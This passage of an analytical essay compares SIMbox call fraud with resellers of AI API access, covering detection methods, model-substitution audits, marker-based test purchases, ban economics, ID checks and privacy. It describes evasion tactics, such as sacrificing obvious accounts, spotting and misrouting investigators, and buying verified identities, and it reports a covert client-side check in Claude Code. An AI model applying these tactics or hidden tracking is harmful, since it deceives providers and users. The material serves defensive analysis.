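Test calls are more likely to reach busy cards than quiet ones. A card that handles 40 diverted calls a day is 40 times as likely to receive a test call as a card that handles one. The confirmed examples therefore include too many busy cards, which are also the easiest to detect from call records.

Fraudsters make this bias worse when they deliberately let the operator catch their most obvious cards. The operator blocks those cards and thinks its checks are working, while the better-disguised cards stay in service. Kouam and colleagues cite earlier articles for this practice and do not estimate how common it is.

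In an invented example, a fraudster has 1,000 SIM cards, of which 200 are naive and 800 are disguised to imitate ordinary subscribers. Test calls catch 100 cards, and the fraudster has arranged for 90 of them to be naive. The operator trains a detector that finds 95% of naive cards and 10% of disguised ones. Its recall is about 87% when measured on cards with the same mix as the 100 caught. Across all 1,000 cards, it finds 190 naive and 80 disguised cards, so its real recall is 27%.

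More test calls would not correct the error if the fraudster also chose which cards answered them. The operator needs a method whose results do not depend on that choice.

### Listening for gaps in the sound

A SIMbox call crosses the internet before it reaches the mobile network, and some of the packets that carry the sound arrive late or not at all. The SIMbox either leaves a short silence or fills the gap with sound based on the preceding packets. Reaves and colleagues built Ammit, a program that looks for both in the sound a base station receives from a phone. Sound can also be lost on the radio link, but the base station can detect this loss, so Ammit can allow for it.

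The researchers sent 100 recordings from a computer in Thailand through a real SIMbox to a base station in their laboratory. Ammit detected 87% of the calls, using about 30 seconds of sound from each. It flagged none when the researchers played the same recordings into an ordinary phone. This test is too small to show that false alarms are very rare, because a program that wrongly flags 3% of calls would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in 100.

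Another test simulated SIM cards that made 20 calls each. Ammit flagged a card if at least a quarter of its calls seemed to have crossed the internet. The table shows the share of SIMbox cards that Ammit found. G.711 and GSM-FR are two common ways of encoding speech.

| Packets lost | G.711, gaps left silent | GSM-FR, gaps left silent | GSM-FR, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 28% | 100% |
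| 2% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Filling the gaps makes the call sound better but leaves a pattern that is rare in speech. A SIMbox owner with a good connection can therefore avoid detection fairly often by leaving the gaps silent. Reaves and colleagues thought losses as low as 1% would be unusual, because internet connections in countries with many SIMboxes were poor. Those connections have probably improved since 2015, which would make Ammit less effective.

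In the simulation, Ammit also wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate cards, presumably one card out of 98. Each simulated customer read the same ten sentences in a different order on every call, so one misleading sentence could have affected all 20 calls. Real conversations vary more, but an operator with 10 million customers could not block cards automatically at a similar error rate.

Some companies legally use the same kind of equipment to connect their office phones to the mobile network. Their calls can have the same gaps. Ammit can therefore detect the equipment but not whether the operator has agreed to its use.

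### Recognising the device

When a device joins a mobile network, it sends a list of the radio frequencies, encryption methods and other functions it supports. *Preventing SIM Box Fraud Using Device Model Fingerprinting* (Oh, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) used these lists to recognise a device's model without trusting its device identity, which a SIMbox can fake. The paper started with 31,118 features and kept 922 after removing those that depend on the customer or the connection.

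The tests covered 85 phones, six SIMboxes and 11 other devices, such as routers and smartwatches. The phones had 83 different fingerprints. In each of the two pairs that shared a fingerprint, the phones were similar models from the same manufacturer. No phone had the same fingerprint as a SIMbox, partly because a typical SIMbox has one antenna per radio module and cannot combine several frequencies as most phones do.

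An operator could therefore refuse a device that claims to be a phone but has a SIMbox's fingerprint. SIMboxes are harder to tell apart from other machines, many of which use similar radio modules. Oh and colleagues propose that operators let machines make voice calls only if their owners have registered them. A SIMbox could still make calls by claiming the identity of a registered machine with the same fingerprint.

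The operator also has to keep its list of fingerprints up to date. Oh and colleagues tested their list on 15 phones of models it already covered, and it failed to recognise three because their firmware had changed. Under the proposed rules, the operator would have refused service to those three phones until it updated the list. The researchers expect the updates to be manageable because manufacturers send operators new phones and firmware before release. Oh and colleagues have since said they were testing the system with a major Korean operator.

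The delay test for remote SIM cards in *SigN* also works before a card has made any calls, because the operator can start the test whenever a device is connected.

### Why operators still rely on call records

Kouam and colleagues explain that operators already have call records and can search them without affecting the network. A method that uses sound or fingerprints has to run at hundreds or thousands of base stations. They add that monitoring every local call raises privacy concerns, and that the technical standards behind the fingerprints change about every three months.

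Reaves and colleagues see fewer obstacles. Their program, Ammit, ran about 150 times faster than real time on a 2011 desktop computer, and it does not analyse who is speaking or what they say. They also point out that operators already monitor call quality automatically. But installing and maintaining the program across a whole network would still take money and staff.

An operator that only wants confirmed examples could measure the authentication delay of 10,000 randomly chosen SIM cards instead of covering the whole network. If 0.5% of all cards were in remote SIM banks, the sample would include about 50 of them. That is few compared with the thousands of SIM identities in the American study, but the sample would include disguised cards in their true proportion, so the operator could measure what share of SIM-bank cards its call-record detector catches. None of these studies tried this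 approach.

### Buying from a relay

The methods that examine calls and devices have no direct AI counterpart, because an API request carries no sound and involves no SIM card. Test calls have a counterpart because many relays sell access to anyone who pays, including an investigator who wants to send test requests through them.

An investigator working for the provider could open an account with a relay, pay like any other customer and ask the model to correct a paragraph containing a marker, such as an invented 16-letter product name that has never appeared in the provider's traffic. The provider would watch for that name in incoming requests, and the account that sent it would be the one carrying resold traffic. No provider seems to have published results from this method, so its success rate is unknown.

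The relay can't delete the marker, because the corrected paragraph would then lack the product name. It could replace the name before forwarding the request and restore it in the answer, but it would have to do this for every unusual word its customers wrote.

If a contract bars the provider from keeping prompts, the provider could look for the marker as requests arrive, or use a marker based on the length and timing of requests. For example, the investigator might send five requests at agreed times, each longer than the last by a chosen number of tokens. The differences in length stay the same even if the relay adds the same hidden instructions to each request.

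A marker is stronger evidence than any usage pattern, but it does not prove that the account's owner is a reseller. The owner could be a company whose key someone has stolen, an aggregator with a relay among its customers, or a shop with an unprotected support bot, which Willison (2026) says relays exploit. A provider that used all these accounts as examples of relays would train its detector to flag victims.

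### Requests that never reach the provider

A test purchase finds nothing if the relay answers with a cheaper model from another company. Audits of relays suggest that this happens often enough to matter.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three relay services, out of the 17 services they had identified. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API but only about 37% through each relay. They also compared the answers with the typical responses, or fingerprints, of known models. Of the 24 combinations of relay and model, 11 failed this check and three more differed substantially from the official model.

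According to Zhang and colleagues, a low score shows that the relay is not delivering the official model's performance, but it does not identify the cause. A fingerprint that matches another model is better evidence of substitution, though still not proof. The researchers do not extend their results to the other 14 services.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays and newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the official model answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong. In the first round, seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is only suggestive.

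Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Seven changed from suspicious to unsuspicious or the reverse, so a marker that doesn't arrive one week might arrive the next.

These relays may not be typical of the Chinese market. The researchers chose most of them from relays that had an English interface and accepted a credit card or PayPal, and they sent every request from the United States. An investigator testing the relays Qian describes would need to pay through WeChat or Alipay, as their usual customers do.

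*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) also reports model substitution among ten commercial gateways. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its mistakes are consistent enough to help identify it. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution. With so few comparisons, however, even a method with a 17% false alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a change in instructions or settings can shift a model's answers enough to make it look like a different model.

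A relay can also forward some requests to the real model and answer the rest with a substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "routing dilution" and describes how to estimate how much traffic goes to the substitute. If a relay forwards 20% of requests, chosen at random, a single marked request has a 20% chance of reaching the provider, and the chance that at least one of ten gets there is 89%. Sending more requests does not help if the relay chooses which customers get the substitute and the investigator is one of them.

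The provider can combine an audit with a marker, because each helps to interpret the other:

| Marker reaches the provider | Answers resemble the official model's | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The relay forwards requests, and the provider has found an account |
| Yes | No | The relay forwards only some requests, or changes the instructions or answers |
| No | Yes | The request went through a cloud platform, or the relay altered the marker |
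| No | No | The relay probably uses a substitute |

To find an account on a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic would need that platform's help.

A relay that always substitutes another model has no account for the provider to find, so its absence from the provider's sample is not a gap. It cheats its customers and damages the provider's reputation, but it does not give anyone access to the provider's model.

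### One purchase finds one account

A successful purchase reveals only the account that handled the request. If a relay has 500 accounts and picks one at random each time, 500 marked requests would reveal about 316 of them. Finding 90% would take about 1,150 requests, which is cheap when each costs a fraction of a cent.

A relay that keeps each customer on one account is much more expensive to investigate. Each customer account would reveal only one of the relay's accounts, however many requests the investigator sent, so the investigator would need about 1,150 customer accounts. With a $5 minimum deposit, these would cost $5,750. If the relay had a pool of 20,000 accounts, they would reveal about 1,120 of them, or less than 6%.

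That is still more than twice the 500 devices in the American SIMbox study. A detector does not need examples of every account in a pool, and it would learn more from 20 accounts at each of 50 relays than from 1,000 accounts at one. Test purchases are therefore more useful for training and checking a detector than for finding a whole pool.

Relays could also sacrifice accounts, much as SIMbox owners sacrifice SIM cards. A relay might put new customers on free-credit accounts, which it expects to lose anyway, and move them to better accounts after a month. An investigator who bought only small amounts would then find the free-credit accounts. To find the better ones, the provider would have to keep some of its test accounts active for months.

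If the provider closes each account as soon as a marker arrives, the relay's operator can work out which customer is the investigator. Suppose an account with 28 customers closes, and the operator moves them to 28 different accounts. If one of those accounts closes a day later, the operator has good reason to suspect the customer moved there. The operator could then send that customer to a substitute model, just as a SIMbox owner sends test calls by a legitimate route.

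Test purchases can also expose companies that do not present themselves as relays. If an investigator had bought access to Moonshot's own model while the company was secretly forwarding requests to Claude, a marker might have turned up in Anthropic's records. But Moonshot forwarded only some of its customers' requests, so the investigator might have needed many attempts. Test purchases can't expose a company that uses an account pool only for its own staff or to collect training data, because it sells no access to the pool. Some of the distillers that providers most want to find work this way.

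### Scanning the internet for relay servers

A relay needs a server that its customers can reach, so outsiders can search for it without buying anything. The security company Team Cymru ran such a search in 2026. Markovic reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. Of the first group, 9,456 ran sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service.

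The servers were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of the servers. A provider that refused traffic from a few hosting companies would block fewer than half of the servers, and would also cut off legitimate customers who rent from those companies.

The figure of 80,000 is a count of servers, not businesses or accounts. Someone can install the same free software for personal use or to share a subscription with a few friends, and one business can run many servers. The scan is good evidence that relay software is widespread, but it does not show how many people sell access or how much they sell.

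Team Cymru also examined the traffic of 304 relays running on rented servers in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to these relays and downloaded more than 7 terabytes from them. The relays clearly had users in the region, although the number of addresses may differ from the number of people.

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru considers the volume consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it could not see the prompts or answers and could not confirm distillation.

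The ratio of 58 to 1 also does not distinguish a distiller from a group of programmers. In the earlier example, the account shared by 28 programmers sent 150 input tokens for each output token, although bytes and tokens are not directly comparable. A distiller that wanted long, reasoned answers might even have a lower ratio.

Far more relays may have been using Claude than the 17 that contacted Anthropic directly. That count leaves out any that went through residential proxies, Bedrock or separate account pools.

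It gave the relays' addresses to the AI providers affected. A provider can search its records for accounts that sent requests from those addresses and treat them as likely relays. It should check these accounts before using them as confirmed examples, because some may belong to people who run the software for themselves, and hosting companies reassign addresses to new customers. The list also over-represents relays that don't hide their servers' addresses from the provider. A detector trained only on these accounts might learn to recognise traffic from rented servers and miss the same relay behind a residential proxy.

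### Estimating how many relays remain hidden

Test purchases and internet scans find relay accounts in different ways, so a provider can compare their results to estimate how many accounts each method misses. In a hypothetical example, purchases confirm 400 relay accounts and the addresses found by scans lead to 300, with 60 found by both. Purchases therefore found 20% of the accounts that scans found (60 of 300). If purchases found the same share of all relay accounts, the total is about 400 ÷ 0.2 = 2,000.

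This estimate assumes that the two methods find accounts independently. In practice, both are probably better at finding large, carelessly run relays that sell openly, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. Private pools behind residential proxies are almost impossible to find by either method, so the estimate leaves them out.

Premise 5 is therefore fairly sound for relays that sell to the public. A provider can buy confirmed examples cheaply, and each is much stronger evidence than an unusual usage pattern. The premise is weak for private pools, where the provider has to rely on shared payment details, partners' reports or mistakes by the pools' operators.

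A provider also needs confirmed legitimate accounts to measure false alarms, and these are harder to get than they seem. Hagos used randomly chosen subscribers as legitimate examples. If an AI provider did the same with 15,000 accounts, and 0.5% of accounts belonged to relays, the sample would include about 75 relay accounts. A detector with 91% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag about 68 of them, along with one or two legitimate accounts. The provider would count all 70 or so as false alarms and calculate a false positive rate of 0.46%, which is 46 times the true rate.

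Staff would have to investigate the 70 flagged accounts one by one to correct this. Test purchases could confirm that some belong to relays but could not clear the rest, because an account that never receives a marker may be legitimate or may belong to a relay the investigator has not bought access from.

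## What a provider can do with a detection

Once a detector finds a relay's account, the provider has to decide how to respond. Premise 6 of the analogy is that cutting off the account hurts the relay.

### How soon a ban has to come

When an operator blocks a SIM card, the SIMbox's control server switches to another card from the bank. When a provider bans an account, a relay's software can likewise send the next request through a different one. The relay's customers keep the same server address, key and prepaid balance, so they may not notice the ban. Qian says suppliers can easily set up a new proxy within hours.

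A ban therefore causes a loss only if it comes before the account has paid for itself:

payback time = cost of the account ÷ income per day

The table uses the costs from the earlier examples. Suppose each SIM card carries four diverted calls a day, worth $7.20 to the fraudster, and each AI account carries $70 of usage a day, which the relay sells for $10.

| What the provider cuts off | Cost of a replacement | Payback time |
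|---|---|---|
| SIM card | $2 | 7 hours |
| Monthly AI subscription | $200 | 20 days |
| AI account opened with a stolen card | $5 | 12 hours |
| AI account with $5 of free credit | $0.50 | 1.2 hours |

If a provider takes a week to gather evidence, the relay still loses $130 on a subscription, but a week is far too long for an account opened with a stolen card. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic closed some distillers' accounts less than two hours after they started. At that speed, a stolen-card account would earn less than a dollar. But the distillers were trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which is much easier to recognise than a stranger's programming work.

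Refunds weaken the penalty of a ban. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude account bans, describes a user whose new subscription Anthropic closed after one minute and refunded automatically. A refund is fair to a customer banned by mistake, but a relay that gets its $200 back loses only some time and the cost of a new identity.

Cooperation between companies can make a ban harder for a relay to get around. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud platforms and the authorities. If several providers refuse the same payment card, phone number and proxy, the relay cannot reuse them at any of those companies. Mistakes could spread the same way, so a wrongly banned company might also be refused by its backup supplier.

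### What a false alarm costs

An operator that blocks the wrong SIM card cuts off one phone line. This can be serious for the customer, who may need the phone for work or for a bank's security codes, but it affects few other people. An AI provider that suspends the wrong API account can stop a company's product from working for thousands of users.

*Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a post on a developers' site, describes reports of whole organisations losing access to Claude. It warns that appeals, administrators' access and billing may not stay aligned. A company might therefore lose access to Claude while its subscription keeps running.

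Individual users also describe bans that make little sense. In one of 袁's examples, Anthropic closed an adult's account because its system judged the user to be under 18. Another long-standing customer lost an account, won an appeal, and then subscribed again with the same network connection and payment card without trouble. These stories come from the users themselves, and people with a good explanation are more likely to tell theirs.

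Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that in the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, not just resale. Compared with the previous six months, bans rose about eightfold, overturned bans rose about 25-fold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously.

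### When to suspend, slow down or ask for identification

A provider does not have to choose between suspending an account and ignoring it. It can also limit how fast the account may send requests, or ask the customer to prove their identity. The best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the account belongs to a relay:

expected cost = p × cost if it is a relay + (1 − p) × cost if it is legitimate

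The costs in the next table are invented and cover one month of a flagged subscription. For a relay, they represent the computing and misuse that continue on the account or its replacement, and for a legitimate customer, lost business and staff time. The last three columns use the precisions of the three detectors in the earlier example with two million accounts.

| Response | Cost if legitimate | Cost if a relay | Expected cost at p = 8% | At p = 31% | At p = 98% |
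|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $300 | $24 | $93 | $294 |
| Limit speed | $6 | $150 | **$18** | $51 | $147 |
| Ask for verification | $30 | $60 | $32 | **$39** | $59 |
| Suspend | $400 | $20 | $370 | $282 | **$28** |

At a probability of 31%, for example, verification costs 0.31 × $60 + 0.69 × $30, or about $39. With these figures, the provider should do nothing below about 4%, limit speed between 4% and 21%, ask for verification between 21% and 90%, and suspend the account only above 90%. A detector that is right about one flagged account in 12 is therefore still useful if the provider responds mildly, such as by limiting speed.

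The best response is different for an API account that runs a company's product. Suppose that if the account is legitimate, suspension costs $50,000, a speed limit costs $1,000 because the product becomes slow, and verifying the business costs $100 while the product keeps running. If the account belongs to a relay, the remaining harm is $2,000 with no response, $1,000 with a speed limit, $400 with verification and $100 with suspension. The provider should then ask for verification when the probability that the account belongs to a relay is above about 6%, and suspend the account only above 99.4%. It should never limit speed, because verification costs less whether or not the account belongs to a relay.

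Few usage patterns could justify 99.4% certainty. A marked test purchase might justify it if the provider had also ruled out a stolen key and an unprotected chatbot.

### Identity checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that unauthorised resale is one possible reason for a check.

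A relay may abandon an account when the request arrives. In that case the request works like a suspension that a legitimate customer can reverse in a few minutes, which is a large advantage over a ban.

Other relays will pay to get past the identity check. Qian describes AI-generated identity documents, deepfakes that pass a live face check, and agents who travel to poorer countries to recruit people willing to complete the check in person. 袁 reports that sellers on Telegram advertise accounts they say have already passed. Qian argues more broadly that every control creates a market for defeating it. China's internet censorship created a market for VPNs, and phone verification created one for foreign numbers.

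That argument makes a persuasive case that relays will survive, but a control that raises their costs can still be worth having. Qian mentions that people's iris scans, collected for the Worldcoin identity project, sold for under $30. If a verified identity for an AI account also cost $30, a stolen-card account would cost $35 instead of $5. It would need $245 of usage to break even, and the provider would have three and a half days to find it before then, instead of 12 hours. Accounts opened for $5 of free credit would no longer be worth buying, but a $200 subscription would cost only 15% more.

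The calculation also makes Qian's argument precise. Suppose verified identities become so cheap that asking for one reduces the harm from a relay only from $300 to $270. At a probability of 31%, verification then costs $104, which is worse than doing nothing, because it troubles legitimate customers for almost no benefit.

Some of the harm falls on people who use neither the relay nor the model. Someone paid to show their face for an AI account may later find that a criminal has used the same images to open a bank account, and neither the provider nor the relay bears that harm.

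### Ownership rules and the measures of mid-2026

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 is harder to enforce with usage records than a limit on resale is. A subsidiary in Singapore may have an ordinary office, pay its bills and use Claude for its own software. Anthropic cannot tell from the subsidiary's traffic who owns its shares. The details Anthropic requests from organisations would expose an invented company, but a shell company has a genuine name, address and registration number.

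In July 2026, Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, reported that Anthropic was increasing its detection measures. Earlier reports had described Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, using overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, lists the routes that Anthropic reportedly meant to close:

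- personal accounts that employees open abroad and their company pays for
- company accounts bought by an overseas subsidiary and shared with engineers in China over an internal network
- access to Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud
- relays

According to the article, large companies rarely use relays, because they do not want to expose their code. A relay detector would therefore miss much of the use that the ownership rule forbids.

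From late June, many users in the affected regions lost personal and team accounts without warning, according to 凤凰网. Enforcement was still uneven in November. EconoTimes describes one user who said Anthropic had accepted a Chinese passport and later revoked access. Another passed a check on 31 October and lost the account after a second check on 12 November, while other holders of Chinese passports kept their accounts. The rules concern where a person is and who controls a company, not nationality, so a Chinese engineer living in Berlin should be eligible but may have to prove it more than once.

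The trade evidently survived the summer. In October, IANS described the Chinese market for resold Claude access as expanding rapidly.

### Limits, charges and lost revenue

Anthropic also uses measures that leave an account open. 许 reports that accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning face stricter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. That condition follows the same logic as the expected-cost calculation, because a small mistaken charge does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

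These measures make repeated attempts expensive for a distiller, but a relay whose customers write ordinary software would rarely trigger them. Some lawful developers have also had to update their programs because new API accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier context in some models.

Providers have a financial reason to be lenient. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. 袁 reports that, according to Anthropic's share-offering prospectus, about 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. That is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion. Some of those violations had nothing to do with resale, but even a fraction of that revenue would be a substantial sum to turn away.

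### What the police can seize

A SIMbox has to be in the country whose calls it delivers, so police can find and seize it. In October 2025, authorities from Austria, Estonia and Latvia searched 26 places and seized 1,200 SIMboxes and 40,000 SIM cards, according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025). They also arrested seven suspects and took down five servers. The network rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries, and its customers opened the 49 million fake accounts mentioned earlier. It did not bypass termination fees.

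Call records helped the police find a similar network in Lithuania. Vilnius County Police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* reports that officers noticed unusually heavy use of prepaid cards in certain mobile network cells. The records led them to three sites, but the equipment was hard to pinpoint because it was inside large commercial buildings. After investigating for more than two months, they seized nearly 200 SIMboxes and about 75,000 SIM cards.

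Raids are expensive for SIMbox owners, who lose their equipment as well as their cards, but raids have not ended the trade. Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026) reports that police in Riga seized another 150 SIMboxes with about 4,450 active cards in September 2026, less than a year after the first Latvian raids. American investigators have seized more than 500,000 SIM cards and 1,900 SIMboxes since 2024, but HSToday's *ICE HSI Dismantles ‘SIM Farms’ in Nationwide Cyber Fraud Crackdown* reports only one criminal arrest and 11 administrative arrests in those cases.

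Police can also pursue the people who supply the SIM cards. Indian police arrested a phone company's distributor who had allegedly issued more than 700 SIM cards fraudulently for one SIMbox operation, according to Free Press Journal's *CBI Arrests Airtel Distributor Over Illegal SIM Sales Linked To Cyber Frauds* (2026).

A relay has much less to seize. Its program is free, its server is rented, and its accounts are lists of passwords or keys. If a hosting company closes the server, the owner can install the program on one in another country. The owner may also live where the authorities have little interest in the case. Qian says transfer stations are technically illegal in China because they have not registered as AI services, but that the government is not especially motivated to stop people using American models.

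Police have closed other services that run entirely on software. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes action by eight countries against a website that sold internet addresses in 102 countries. The website had obtained the addresses by infecting people's devices with malware. The Hacker News' *First VPN Dismantled in Global Takedown Over Use by 25 Ransomware Groups* (2026) reports the closure of a criminal VPN in May 2026, after an investigation that began in December 2021.

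Both services were involved in serious crime, so many governments had a reason to cooperate. Reselling access against a provider's terms is mainly a breach of contract, although a relay that uses stolen cards or keys is also involved in theft. It may therefore be more practical to raid a relay's suppliers than the relay itself. Closing SIM farms and illegal proxy networks, for example, could raise the price of the phone numbers and proxies needed for new accounts.

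### The privacy cost of reading prompts

Call records show where people go and whom they call, but not what they say. The best signals of a shared AI subscription, such as the number of user names, come from the prompts, so a provider has to search all customers' prompts, even those of customers who have done nothing suspicious.

The prompts may contain medical questions, unpublished research or a company's source code. Software can do the counting and keep only the totals, which is less intrusive than having staff read conversations. But if suspending an account could stop a company's product from working, someone usually has to examine the account first, and the totals may not be enough to decide whether to suspend it.

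A hidden check in Claude Code caused a dispute about trust in mid-2026. According to 凤凰网, the security researcher Adnane Khan found that versions released since April checked whether the user had set a custom API address, as a relay's customers do. If so, the program read the computer's time zone. When the zone matched certain regions, it changed the hyphens in the date sent with each prompt to slashes, and the apostrophe in "Today's" to an almost identical character.

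A relay that forwards the prompt unchanged also forwards the mark, so the provider can learn roughly where the customer is. An Anthropic employee confirmed the check, described it as an experiment from March and said the next version would remove it. Once relays knew about the mark, they could have erased it by restoring the ordinary characters. Users also learned that a program with access to their files was secretly reporting something about them.

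Identity checks expose customers in a different way, because an outside company, Persona, collects and holds their documents and selfies. Anthropic says that it can view these when necessary, for example during an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems or use them to train models. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Persona also collects measurements of the user's face, which count as biometric data. If those measurements are stolen, the customer can't change them the way they could change a password.

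A selective ID check affects fewer people than a search of every prompt. It is unclear how many fewer, because Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users it asks for ID, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

### Closing the price gap

Operators and providers can also reduce resale without detecting anyone, by removing the difference in price that makes it profitable.

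In the earlier phone example, Bob's operator charges 20 cents a minute for calls from abroad and 2 cents for local ones. Suppose SIMboxes carry 70% of the incoming international minutes. The operator earns an average of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4 cents a minute on them. It would earn more by lowering the international fee to 8 cents if that brought all the calls back to the normal route.

A lower fee might not bring all the calls back. At 8 cents a minute, a fraudster still gains 60 cents from a ten-minute call, and a $2 SIM card pays for itself after four calls instead of two. To remove all the profit, the operator would have to charge 2 cents a minute for every call, and would then earn less than it does now. Lower fees are therefore most attractive to an operator that is already losing most of its international traffic to SIMboxes.

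An AI provider can narrow its own price gap by capping subscription usage, or close it by charging for every token. If a $200 plan stops at $600 of usage a month, a relay that splits the plan among customers has to charge at least 33 cents per dollar of usage to cover the plan's price, instead of the usual 14. If the provider charges everyone the same rate per token, splitting an account gives no discount, though resellers can still offer one by using stolen cards or free credits.

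This affects legitimate customers too. The programmer in the earlier example, whose agents use about $2,000 worth of tokens a month, would reach the $600 cap in nine days. Metered prices would also end the predictable monthly bill, which is one reason people choose a subscription. But customers would pay according to how much they use, and nobody would lose an account because a detector made a mistake.

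Price changes work better against SIMboxes than against AI relays because phone calls can always take the normal route. Once that route is cheap enough, carriers have no reason to use a SIMbox. A programmer in Shanghai cannot buy Claude from Anthropic at any price, so a relay can charge the full price plus a fee and still find customers. Raising the price of shared subscriptions would drive away customers looking for a discount, but the relay would keep the people the regional ban is meant to exclude.

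Only changing the ban would reduce that demand. In a February 2025 interview that 袁 recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI companies could offer China API access for work such as drug development while restricting military uses. Anthropic has since tightened its rules instead. Even under Amodei's proposal, the company would have to know which customers were developing drugs, which a relay hides.
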